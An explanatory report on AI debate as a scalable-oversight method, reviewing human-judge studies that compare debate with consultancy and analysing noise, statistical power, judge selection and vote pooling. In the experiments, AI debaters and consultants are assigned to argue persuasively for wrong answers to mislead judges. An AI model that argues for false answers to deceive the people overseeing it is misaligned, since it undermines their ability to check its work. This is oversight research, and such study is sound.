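# Noise and low statistical power in human judgments of AI debates

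## How people judge AI debates, and where chance enters the result

AI debate is a proposed approach to scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI work that exceeds the checker's own ability. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives refutation. If this holds, a system that learns to win debates also learns to tell the truth.

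The judge can be a person or another language model. Since 2022 several groups have run debates with human judges and counted how often the judges picked the right answer. Some found a large benefit from debate and others found none. This section explains how such an experiment runs and how far chance alone could move its result.

### Debate, consultancy and the hidden text

A debate experiment needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) took its questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. It used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long and kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Of the four answer options for each question, it kept the correct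 one and the most tempting wrong one.

The two debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the short passages they quote. This gives the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks, as a very capable AI system would have, while the experimenter can still check the verdict against a known answer. Fiction suits this purpose because judges can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. The hidden text is only a stand-in for superior ability, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill.

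In this study, the judge starts each debate by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Next, the judge comments or asks questions, the debaters reply in turn, and the cycle repeats. Each speech can run to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, and the software highlights genuine quotes so that debaters cannot invent evidence. After every round, the judge updates the probabilities and decides whether to continue. The final probabilities are the verdict.

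To measure what the second debater adds, the researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for one answer. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the correct answer or a wrong one. The consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, which keeps the total amount of text equal. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of current training methods, in which a model earns human approval for sounding right whether or not it is right.

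One question shows how a judge reaches a verdict. It is about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In the version with human debaters, the judge began at 50% for each. Debater A quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of small arms and had complained that a Russian framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, saying that A had not mentioned arms, though A had. A round later the judge apologised for the mistake and moved to 60% for A. Debater A then quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

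A different judge judged the same question in consultancy, with a human consultant defending answer B. This judge asked for quotes, a plot summary, and the opening and closing lines of the story. The consultant supplied them and conceded that the Cubans end up under arrest, but never quoted the planted invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge gave a 60% probability to B, the wrong answer.

Two more judges considered the question, this time with arguments from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the debate, both sides kept relying on the same few quotes until the judge called the exchange circular and stopped at 65% confidence in A. In the consultancy, GPT-4 was assigned the correct answer by coin flip, and the judge ended at 99% confidence in A.

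Michael and colleagues picked this example because human debate succeeded where human consultancy failed, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence for it. It also shows how easily a verdict could have been different. The first judge's answer would have been recorded as an error if the judge had stopped one round into the debate, and the human consultant would have been arguing for the truth if the coin had landed the other way.

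### Noise, bias and the standard error

These accidents are noise, meaning variation that would change if someone reran the study with other judges, questions or sessions. Bias is an error that pushes the result the same way each time. A larger sample reduces noise but not bias.

The consultancy protocol may make consultancy look worse than it is, because it forces the adviser to defend a false answer half the time, which an ordinary assistant would not do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore compares debate with a form of consultancy that does not force the adviser to argue for false answers. If the older protocol does exaggerate the benefit of debate, adding judges would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

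Debaters that argue poorly for wrong answers can bias results in the opposite direction, by making judges look more discerning than they are. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that asked people with no programming experience to work out what a piece of code would output, with language models arguing for the possible answers. The researchers dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions.

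Noise has a standard measure. If judges are right with probability *p* and a study collects *n* independent judgments, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy that unlimited similar judgments would give. The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of that true value about 95% of the time. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, halving it takes four times as many judgments.

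Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy over 154 human debates and 74% over 96 human consultancies. The formula gives standard errors of 3.0 and 4.5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two accuracies is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 5.4 points. The observed gap of about 10 points is therefore compatible with a true gap of roughly zero to 20 points.

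The usual test gave a p-value of 0.04, which means that if the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in 25. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The published percentages imply 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy. If one of the correct debate verdicts had been wrong, the same test would have given 0.06. This does not make the finding false, but it shows that with samples of this size, a single verdict can determine whether a result counts as significant.

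The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that several judgments in this study share a judge, a story or a question. Such clustering usually makes the true uncertainty larger. When they reran the comparison allowing for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, again just under 0.05.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and researchers collect 100 independent judgments under each protocol. The standard error of the measured gap is about 6 points, so the measured gap must be at least about 12 points to count as statistically significant. This will happen only a little more than a third of the time. With 300 judgments under each protocol, power rises to about 80%.

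Because a small study has low power, its failure to find a benefit is only weak evidence that there is none, and any benefit it does find is probably overstated. In this example, the true gap is 10 points, but only an observed gap of 12 points or more could pass the test.

### Where the noise comes from

Chance affects the result through the judge, the judge's effort, how judges report confidence, the order of the sessions, the question, the debater and the number of judgments.

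Judges differ widely in accuracy. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the two best judges decided 36 debates between them and were right every time, and the top half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation is luck, because each person judged few debates, but the results of a study with few judges still depend on who they are. The same judge's performance also varies from one session to the next. Judges reached the wrong verdict in 24 of the 154 human debates. The researchers concluded that in nine of these, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater (the one defending the correct answer), much as the Pashkov judge did at first. Six judges stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

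Confidence reports add variation too. Correct verdicts given with 65% and 99% confidence count the same when a study reports accuracy, yet a slight change of mood could have reversed only the less confident one. People also use the scale differently, so one judge's 70% may be another's 90%.

The order of sessions matters because judges learn. Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and told judges the correct answer after every session. Judges therefore came to consultancy with more practice, and the group of participants had changed in the meantime. Differences in practice between judges add noise, but practice that systematically favours whichever protocol comes later creates a bias that a larger sample would not remove.

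Questions vary in difficulty, and some have a faulty answer key. One question in the same study was about the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story. In the story they are medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The judge put 60% on "Unknown", the answer in the key, so the judgment counted as correct, though that had little to do with the quality of the debate. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the answer keys to estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

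The debaters are another source of variation. In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A stronger debater, or the same one on a better day, might have changed some of these verdicts. AI debaters have the same problem. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reviewed every debate that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the model had chosen poor quotes.

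These chance effects average out more as the number of judgments grows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges answered once before hearing any argument and again afterwards. On the first answer, the debate group was 41.3% correct and the consultancy group was 51.3% correct. The protocols cannot explain this 10-point difference because they had not yet begun, but it could come from which people were in each group and which claims they judged. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, for which the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so a gap of this size would not be unusual by chance.

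### The main studies and their results

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first tests on QuALITY questions in 2022. In one study the judges read a single argument for each answer, and in a second they also read one round of rebuttal. The judges had 90 seconds to read the story itself, which judges in the later QuALITY studies could not read. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy in either study.

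Michael and colleagues later ran the longer, interactive debates described above. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of the New York University debate team and six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story but used only AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. They hired 30 judges through an annotation company and retained 21 after a training phase, who then worked through 47 questions over four weeks without feedback. Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference compared with having them read a finished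 transcript. Each question received about 20 of the 953 judgments, so the study provides more information about how people vary than about how questions do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already have opinions, rather than fiction. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics, and used GPT-4o as debater and consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In the mainstream group, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among the sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

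In October 2026, Carro and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges lacked expertise, but no one hid a text from them. Each of the 507 participants judged one case, so practice could not carry over between sessions. They were split among five conditions, some with group discussion, and the comparison of debate with consultancy uses only some of them.

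| Study | Who judged | Judges | Judgments | Questions | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 (one-turn and two-turn) | People with 90 seconds to read the story | – | – | QuALITY | No significant benefit from debate |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Student debaters and researchers | 19 | 413 | About 60 to 110 per condition | Human debate 84%, human consultancy 74%; AI debate 78%, AI consultancy 80% |
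| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Screened and trained annotators | 21 | 953 | 47 | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Online participants, half mainstream and half sceptical | 68 | 896 | 121 | Debate 70.1%, consultancy 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, October 2026 | Online participants without expertise | 507 | 507 | 100 | Debate 41.3% to 57.6%, consultancy 51.3% to 48.8% |

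Carro and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Debate did not help judges in 2022, helped in 2023 when people argued but not when GPT-4 did, and helped again in 2024 with stronger AI debaters. Accuracy after a debate ranges from 58% to 88%. The headline figures also measure different things, since most compare debate with consultancy, while the significant result in the 2026 study compares the same people before and after a debate. Several of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested gained nothing from debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examines where the method breaks down.

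The accuracy gap between debate and consultancy varies much less across studies than accuracy itself. Leaving aside the GPT-4 sessions of 2023, final accuracy was 9 or 10 points higher under debate in all four studies that compared the two. This consistency is some reason to think the advantage is real, but it is weaker support than it looks. The final gap of 9 points in the 2026 study has a standard error of nearly 8, so the gap in that study alone is not distinguishable from zero, and estimates this imprecise would normally differ from each other more than these do.

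## Choosing judges: crowdworkers, trained annotators and experienced debaters

The judges in the main studies varied widely in experience. Some had signed up on a website and judged a single debate, while others had judged more than a hundred before the main test began or had debated competitively at university. A large pool of newcomers shows how people in general respond to debate, but none of them has much practice. Verdicts from a small pool of practised judges are usually more accurate, but they show only how people like those judges respond.

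### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers take short tasks through an online platform, usually with little or no training. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only people with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, then gave them a reading test of about ten minutes, with two questions on each of five short passages. Of the 400 people who took the test, 249 reached the 90% pass mark and 194 went on to judge. The test checked whether people read carefully, not whether they could weigh two opposing arguments well.

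Carro and colleagues screened judges less, recruiting them through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and requiring only that they spoke English as a first language and had 95% of their earlier work approved. Because 507 people judged one case each, no single judge could change the result much. But with only one case per person, researchers can't tell a weak judge from a hard question or select judges based on their earlier performance.

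Researchers can also choose judges by what they already believe. Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half of the judges in each condition to start with a false belief about the general topic, and Rahman and colleagues similarly recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19. If nearly all the judges had started with the right answer, debate could have corrected only a few of them but misled many.

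### Trained annotators

For the follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited judges on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, because they wanted people who would finish whole batches of tasks. The 144 applicants each wrote a paragraph on whether logic or evidence helps more in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers said they started with writing samples partly because judging data is noisy. They rated 56 applicants as strong hires and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. All 32 judged a pilot round, and the 16 most accurate continued to the main experiment. The published test statistics suggest that only 13 of those 16 contributed to the main comparison.

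Khan and colleagues put more effort into selecting and training each judge. They recruited through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. In the first week, each judge answered 24 practice questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions were divided equally among four protocols: debate and consultancy, each with and without live questioning by the judge. They came from an easier set based on magazine articles, so that nobody learned from the answers to the hard science fiction questions.

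The second week was a test on 24 hard questions, this time without answers. Khan and colleagues removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low quality, which left 21 of the 30 recruits. Over the next five weeks, the researchers adjusted their prompts and debating models in seven smaller experiments, which produced another 2,362 judgments, or about 112 per judge. The judges who produced the published 88% accuracy had therefore seen around 160 debates and consultancies before the main test.

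### Experienced debaters and researchers

Michael and colleagues did not select judges by test score. Each student debater in their pool had at least a year of competitive experience, and the only participant from outside the debate and research teams was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The judges also took turns as debaters. Trying to defend a false answer teaches someone which questions are hard to evade, which may make them a better judge.

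The group also met regularly to go over debates that had gone wrong and agree on better tactics, such as asking a consultant for the text surrounding a quote. They mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters, because by then they had a lot of experience with human debates. If this coaching affected the comparison between debate and consultancy, it probably helped consultancy more.

Such a pool suits the study because Michael and colleagues wanted to know how well debate works when everyone involved is good at it. They also gave judges feedback to help them improve. The results are weaker evidence of how well newcomers would judge.

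Six of the paper's seven authors debated and judged. Authors understand the rules, care about the result and will work for months, which reduces careless error. But they also know which result would be interesting, and a judge can always tell a debate from a consultancy. An author who expected debate to work might unintentionally read debates more patiently, or give up on a consultant sooner, which would bias the results rather than add noise.

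The study had some protection against this. Judges did not know the correct answer and competed on a leaderboard that rewarded accurate probabilities, so favouring debate on purpose would have lowered their scores. The software also hid participants' identities until each session was over, although in a group of 19 colleagues some could probably recognise each other's writing. The statistical check that allowed for differences between judges cannot separate a real advantage of debate from an expectation that most of the judges shared. The headline accuracies combine the authors' verdicts with the students', and comparing the two groups would be a direct check.

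### What screening does to the result

Screening judges makes a study more precise by removing some of the variation between them and by raising their accuracy. Higher accuracy reduces noise because the standard error depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.19 when judges are right 75% of the time and 0.11 when they are right 88% of the time. About 56 independent judgments at the higher accuracy give the same standard error as 100 at the lower one.

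The gain from screening judges is smaller than their scores suggest, because scores on a short test reflect luck as well as skill. Suppose 32 judges all have a true accuracy of 75% and each judges 20 pilot questions. By chance alone, the top-scoring half would average about 83% in the pilot, then fall back to 75% in the main experiment. If the judges' true accuracy instead varied with a standard deviation of 7 points, the top-scoring half would average about 9.5 points above the whole group in the pilot, but their true accuracy would be only about 3 points higher. A study should therefore report only verdicts given after selection, as Parrish and colleagues did with their 16 freelancers.

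Another drawback of selecting judges for accuracy is that it requires an answer key, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has one. Khan and colleagues therefore avoided using correct answers from the hard questions to choose judges, and relied on agreement and explanations, which a real overseer could also observe.

Agreement is a good substitute for accuracy only when most judges are right. Let *a* be a judge's accuracy and *c* the share of questions on which the consensus is correct. If the judge's errors are unrelated to those of the group, the judge will agree with the consensus at a rate of

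*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

A 10-point difference in accuracy between two judges then becomes a difference in agreement of 10 × (2*c* − 1) points. When the consensus is right 90% of the time (*c* = 0.9), that is 8 points, so agreement identifies the better judge fairly well. At 60% it is only 2 points, and below 50% the better judge looks worse. Even when the consensus is usually right, a judge who sees through an argument that fools most of the others gets a lower agreement score for it. Filtering by agreement can therefore remove the judges who would have corrected a mistake that the remaining judges share.

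Khan and colleagues checked for this after selecting the judges, and found that ranking them by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. This is reassuring for reading questions with clear answers, but less so for subjects on which many people share a misconception, because the consensus is more likely to be wrong there.

The agreement scores were probably noisy too. In the experiments, the software wrote a new transcript for every judge, so two people with the same question could read debates of different quality, or consultants defending opposite answers. If the selection week worked the same way, some of the judges who left had been given misleading transcripts. The ratings of explanations have a different weakness, since Khan and colleagues based them on writing quality, and someone who writes badly can still judge well.

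A selected pool can still be the right choice. A company that used debate to supervise its models could also screen and train its judges, and 21 practised annotators may be more informative about that setting than 500 newcomers. But researchers should then describe the result as the accuracy of people who passed that particular screening.

### Matching the judges to the questions

Almost any judge is suitable for a debate about a hidden story, but on other subjects the judge's background can affect the results. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran small debate experiments at OpenAI on simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many of them from the book *Thinking Physics*. According to Michael and colleagues, the aim was to explore the limits of debate under the best possible play. A physics graduate and a person who had never studied physics would face quite different tasks even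 with identical transcripts, so readers need to know the judges' backgrounds to interpret their accuracy.

The code-debate pilots at New York University show how hard it can be to create the right knowledge gap through recruitment. The researchers wanted judges who understood far less than the debaters, so they hired five people with no programming experience, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. In each of two pilots, the five judges worked on the same four questions, and each judged two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten of each per pilot.

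Reusing the pool saved time because these people knew how debate and consultancy worked and needed few new instructions. It also made the judges far from typical non-programmers. They had practice in questioning AI debaters and noticing when one contradicted itself, and their written explanations show them doing so. One judge rejected a consultant that had claimed 14 was less than 5, and another noticed that a debater had called its own answer implausible. Judges could also sometimes find the answer without programming experience. One worked through the computation step by step and solved it without relying on the debaters.

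Ten judgments per protocol were too few for a precise comparison. If judges are right 80% of the time, the gap between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 18 points, even before allowing for the shared questions. But the researchers stopped because the dishonest debaters were weak, not because of noise. On harder questions, the models also made too many mistakes on both sides. Judges did well even in consultancy, where a capable dishonest adviser should have misled them often. Hiring more judges, or less experienced ones, would not have improved the debaters. The researchers concluded that the test was not valid and said they did not regard it as evidence against debate.

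### Crowdworkers and trained judges compared

None of these studies randomly assigned the same debates to crowdworkers and trained judges. The pools with more practice had higher published accuracies, but the studies differ in much more than their judges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

| Study | Judges | What they could read of a source text | Length of debate | Debaters | Accuracy after debate |
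|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one-turn | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Whole story, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | Hired writers | About 70% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 selected freelancers | Whole story, for up to five minutes per judgment | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Hired writers | About 78%, leaving out abstentions |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 student debaters and researchers | Quotes only | Judge decides, 2.7 rounds on average | The same 19 people | 84% |
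| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | Quotes only | Three rounds | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific participants | No hidden text | Three rounds | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% |

Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracies are not comparable with those of the two earlier studies. They suspect that debate helped in their study because the debates could run longer, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. They do not include the judges' skill among these reasons.

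Two partial comparisons come closer, because each holds one important feature roughly constant. The freelancers in the two-turn study first read arguments from the same collection that the Mechanical Turk workers had judged. Before seeing any rebuttals, and excluding abstentions, they were right about 78% of the time, compared with about 70% for the Mechanical Turk workers. The difference was similar when people saw only quotes from the story and no arguments (about 81% compared with 73%), so whatever helped the freelancers was not specific to judging arguments.

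The freelancers may have done better because of how they were selected or because they had more time. In a pilot for the one-turn study, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the time explanation, though the freelancers' five minutes is much longer than two. The option to abstain also makes the freelancers' results look better, since they presumably used it on the questions they found hardest.

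The other comparison holds the debating model roughly constant. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates between copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 in the first of their smaller experiments, and their annotators were right at least 86% of the time when they read finished debates. Competitive debating experience therefore gave no visible advantage over screening and practice. But the two groups worked under different rules, with different prompts and questions, and chance could account for the difference because the 78% figure alone has a standard error of 4.4 points.

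Changing the debaters can also change accuracy, even when the judges stay the same. When Khan and colleagues gave their annotators debates between weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, accuracy was lower than in any of their GPT-4 experiments. Researchers would need to rule out an effect like this before attributing a difference in accuracy between two studies to their judges' training.

A fair test would randomly assign finished transcripts to newcomers and trained judges, with the same time limit, payment and instructions. Finished transcripts should be enough, since the annotators in Khan et al. did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. The test would need consultancies as well as debates, because training that raised accuracy by 10 points in both would leave the measured advantage of debate unchanged. Training could also shrink that advantage if it taught judges to catch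 dishonest consultants, or if it brought their debate scores so close to perfect that only their consultancy scores had room to improve.

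## Measuring how far judges differ, and pooling their verdicts

Judges in the same pool finish a study with different scores, partly because some are better at judging and partly because some were luckier. Researchers need to know how much of the spread comes from skill, because training or selecting judges can only change that part. They can also have several people judge each question and combine the verdicts. How much this helps depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

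### Skill and luck in a judge's score

The 19 judges in the study by Michael and colleagues decided 154 human debates, or about eight each. If a judge's true accuracy is 84%, the standard error of a score based on eight debates is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 8), or 13 percentage points. This judge would have a 25% chance of getting all eight right and a 37% chance of getting at least two wrong. So if all 19 judges had this accuracy and each decided eight debates, about five would get every debate right and about seven would score 75% or less. Readers could mistake these chance differences for differences in skill.

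In the actual study, the top half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, but this does not show a difference in skill either. A judge with eight debates must get them all right to reach 90%, and a judge with 84% accuracy does that a quarter of the time. With ten debates, the same judge can make one mistake and still reach 90%, which happens about half the time. Some participants worked much faster than others, so the number of debates per judge probably varied a lot.

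The top two judges provide stronger evidence of skill, since together they were right in all 36 of their debates. Rein later wrote in an online discussion of the results that these judges were David Rein himself and Julian Michael, two of the paper's lead authors. He guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy in human debates to at least 90%, because many mistakes in debates seemed easy to avoid, unlike those in consultancy.

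Two judges with a true accuracy of 84% would get 36 verdicts in a row right about once in 530 attempts. But nobody singled out Rein and Michael in advance, and they were the best of many possible pairs. If they decided 18 debates each, at most eight of the 19 judges can have had that many, and eight people form 28 pairs. The chance that at least one of those pairs would have a perfect record is up to about 5%. Rein and Michael were probably better than the average judge, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 1-in-530 figure suggests.

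Their true accuracy was probably also below 100%. Someone who is right 92% of the time would get 36 in a row about one time in 20. If faulty answer keys limit even a perfect judge to about 92.5%, getting 36 out of 36 also took some luck in which questions came up. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the real ceiling may be higher, since participants could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

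Picking the best scorers after the fact overstates their skill, because their luck does not carry over to later debates. A short screening test has the same problem. In the same online discussion, Michael said that the top two had done comparatively worse in the other settings, though over few sessions. Those settings may have been harder, so the drop does not measure how lucky the two had been.

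Rein and Michael also helped design and run the experiment, so their results are weak evidence of what hired judges could achieve by taking more care. The other judges were right in 94 of their 118 human debates, or 80%.

### A model that separates skill from luck

To check whether changes in who was judging could explain the difference between debate and consultancy, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logit model. Its estimates also show how much the judges differed. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, adding or subtracting an effect can never push a probability above 100% or below zero. In the model, the probability that judge *j* is right in setting *s* (human debate, human consultancy, AI debate or AI consultancy) is

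*σ*(*β*₀ + *β*ₛ + *u*ⱼ + *u*ₛⱼ),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. The *β* terms are fixed effects, which are the same for every judge, and the *u* terms are random effects, which differ from judge to judge.

- *β*₀, the intercept, is the log-odds of a correct verdict for a typical judge in human debate. The estimate is 1.8, which means odds of about six to one, or 86%.
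- *β*ₛ is the change from human debate to another setting. For human consultancy it is −0.7, which halves the odds to about three to one, or 75%.
- *u*ⱼ is the judge's general skill, which raises or lowers accuracy in every setting. The model treats the judges' values as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The estimated variance of that distribution is 0.2.
- *u*ₛⱼ is the judge's additional strength or weakness in one particular setting. It has its own variance in each setting: zero in human debate, 0.3 in human consultancy, 0.6 in AI debate and 2.8 in AI consultancy.

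A variance of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45. In human debate, a judge one standard deviation below average has log-odds of about 1.35, or an accuracy of about 80%, and a judge one standard deviation above average has log-odds of 2.25, or an accuracy of about 90%. Roughly two thirds of judges would fall between these values. The ranges are wider in the other settings, where the setting-specific variance is added to the general variance.

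| Setting | Sessions per judge | Typical judge | Total variance between judges | One standard deviation below | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 8 | 86% | 0.2 | 79% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 5 | 75% | 0.5 | 60% | 86% |
| AI debate | 5 | 79% | 0.8 | 60% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 4 | 86% | 3.0 | 52% | 97% |

The typical judge here is the median judge, whose accuracy can differ from the average across all judges. In AI consultancy, the typical judge's accuracy is 86%, and weak judges fall much further below that than strong judges can rise above it. The model therefore implies an average of about 78%, close to the 80% the study measured.

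In human debate, the estimates imply that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, while luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 13 points to scores based on eight debates. Squaring these figures gives the variances, which add, so skill accounts for only about 15% of the variance in scores. A judge would have to decide about 44 debates for skill and luck to contribute equally.

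Researchers can also use such a model to correct individual scores by pulling them towards the average, more strongly for judges who have decided fewer debates. Under the published estimates, a judge with 18 correct verdicts out of 18 most likely has a true accuracy of about 90%. For a judge with five out of eight, a raw score of 63%, the most likely figure is about 82%.

The variance estimates are uncertain, especially the one for AI consultancy. With about four sessions per judge, each judge's score has a standard error of 20 percentage points. If every judge had a true accuracy of 80%, 41% of them would still get all four right, and 18% would get two or fewer right. The range from 52% to 97% is therefore a rough guess. More sessions per judge would help only up to a point, because 19 judges is a small sample. Even if researchers knew each judge's true skill exactly, the estimated variance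 would have a standard error of about a third of its value.

Still, judges might plausibly differ more with AI consultants, because GPT-4 was bad at hiding whether it was arguing for the right answer and some judges knew how to exploit this. In feedback sessions, participants advised each other to ask it for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, because its replies often revealed this. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it was arguing for the right one. A judge who had learned these tricks could do very well, unlike one who treated GPT-4 like a human consultant.

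The model includes the judge but not the question or the debaters, so a judge who got hard questions would look less skilled. Separating a judge's skill from the difficulty of the questions requires several people to judge the same debate. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to compare the language model Llama 3.1 405B with 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters assessed each of 100 debates. They decided who had won, not which side was factually correct, so their ratings could show disagreement but not which raters were more accurate.

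### Why judges differ more in consultancy

Khan and colleagues could compare their judges more precisely because each of the 21 evaluated about 23 debates and 23 consultancies in the main test. Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. When the consultant was honest, it varied about as little as in debate, so nearly all the extra variation came from consultancies with dishonest consultants.

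This fits how the two protocols work. In a debate, even a judge who asks no useful questions can read the opponent's counter-evidence. In a consultancy, a judge facing a dishonest consultant has to notice that something is missing and then either get the consultant to reveal it or decide not to trust the answer. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In another 14%, the judge went along with a dishonest consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

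The coin flip that assigns the consultant's side also adds chance variation to a judge's accuracy. If a judge believes every consultant, the judge's accuracy equals the share of consultants who were honest, and over 23 consultancies that share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Khan and colleagues therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. Under this method, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, however the coin flips land.

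Some of the remaining spread is also luck. Each judge faced only about 11 dishonest consultants. The error counts suggest that judges were right against them no more than about two thirds of the time, which gives each judge's score a standard error of about 14 points. For 23 debates at 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 points. Scores against dishonest consultants would therefore be about twice as spread out as debate scores even if all the judges were equally skilled. The comparison by Khan and colleagues does not remove this effect. The mixed-effects model allows for luck, and for human debaters and consultants it also gives a higher variance in consultancy (0.5) than in debate (0.2).

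If this pattern is real, changing the judges will affect consultancy scores more than debate scores. Two studies could then report similar accuracy in debate but quite different advantages for debate over consultancy, only because the judges in one study were more suspicious.

### Combining verdicts by vote

When several people judge the same question, researchers can take the majority verdict. If three judges are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

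*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three independent judges are each right 88% of the time, their majority vote is right 96% of the time, which removes about two thirds of the errors. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this result. If independent judges are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the group grows, but if they are each right less than half the time, it approaches zero.

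| Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Voting helps weak judges much less than good ones. Three judges who are each 59% accurate gain only about 4 points by voting, and seven such judges voting together are still less accurate than a single judge who is 75% accurate.

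A majority vote doesn't account for how sure each judge was. In a confidence-weighted vote, researchers add up the probabilities the judges gave to each answer and choose the answer with the larger total. Suppose one judge gives answer A a probability of 95%, while two others lean towards B and give A 45% and 40%. B wins the majority vote by two to one, but A wins the weighted vote by 180 to 120. Weighting is an improvement only if confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones.

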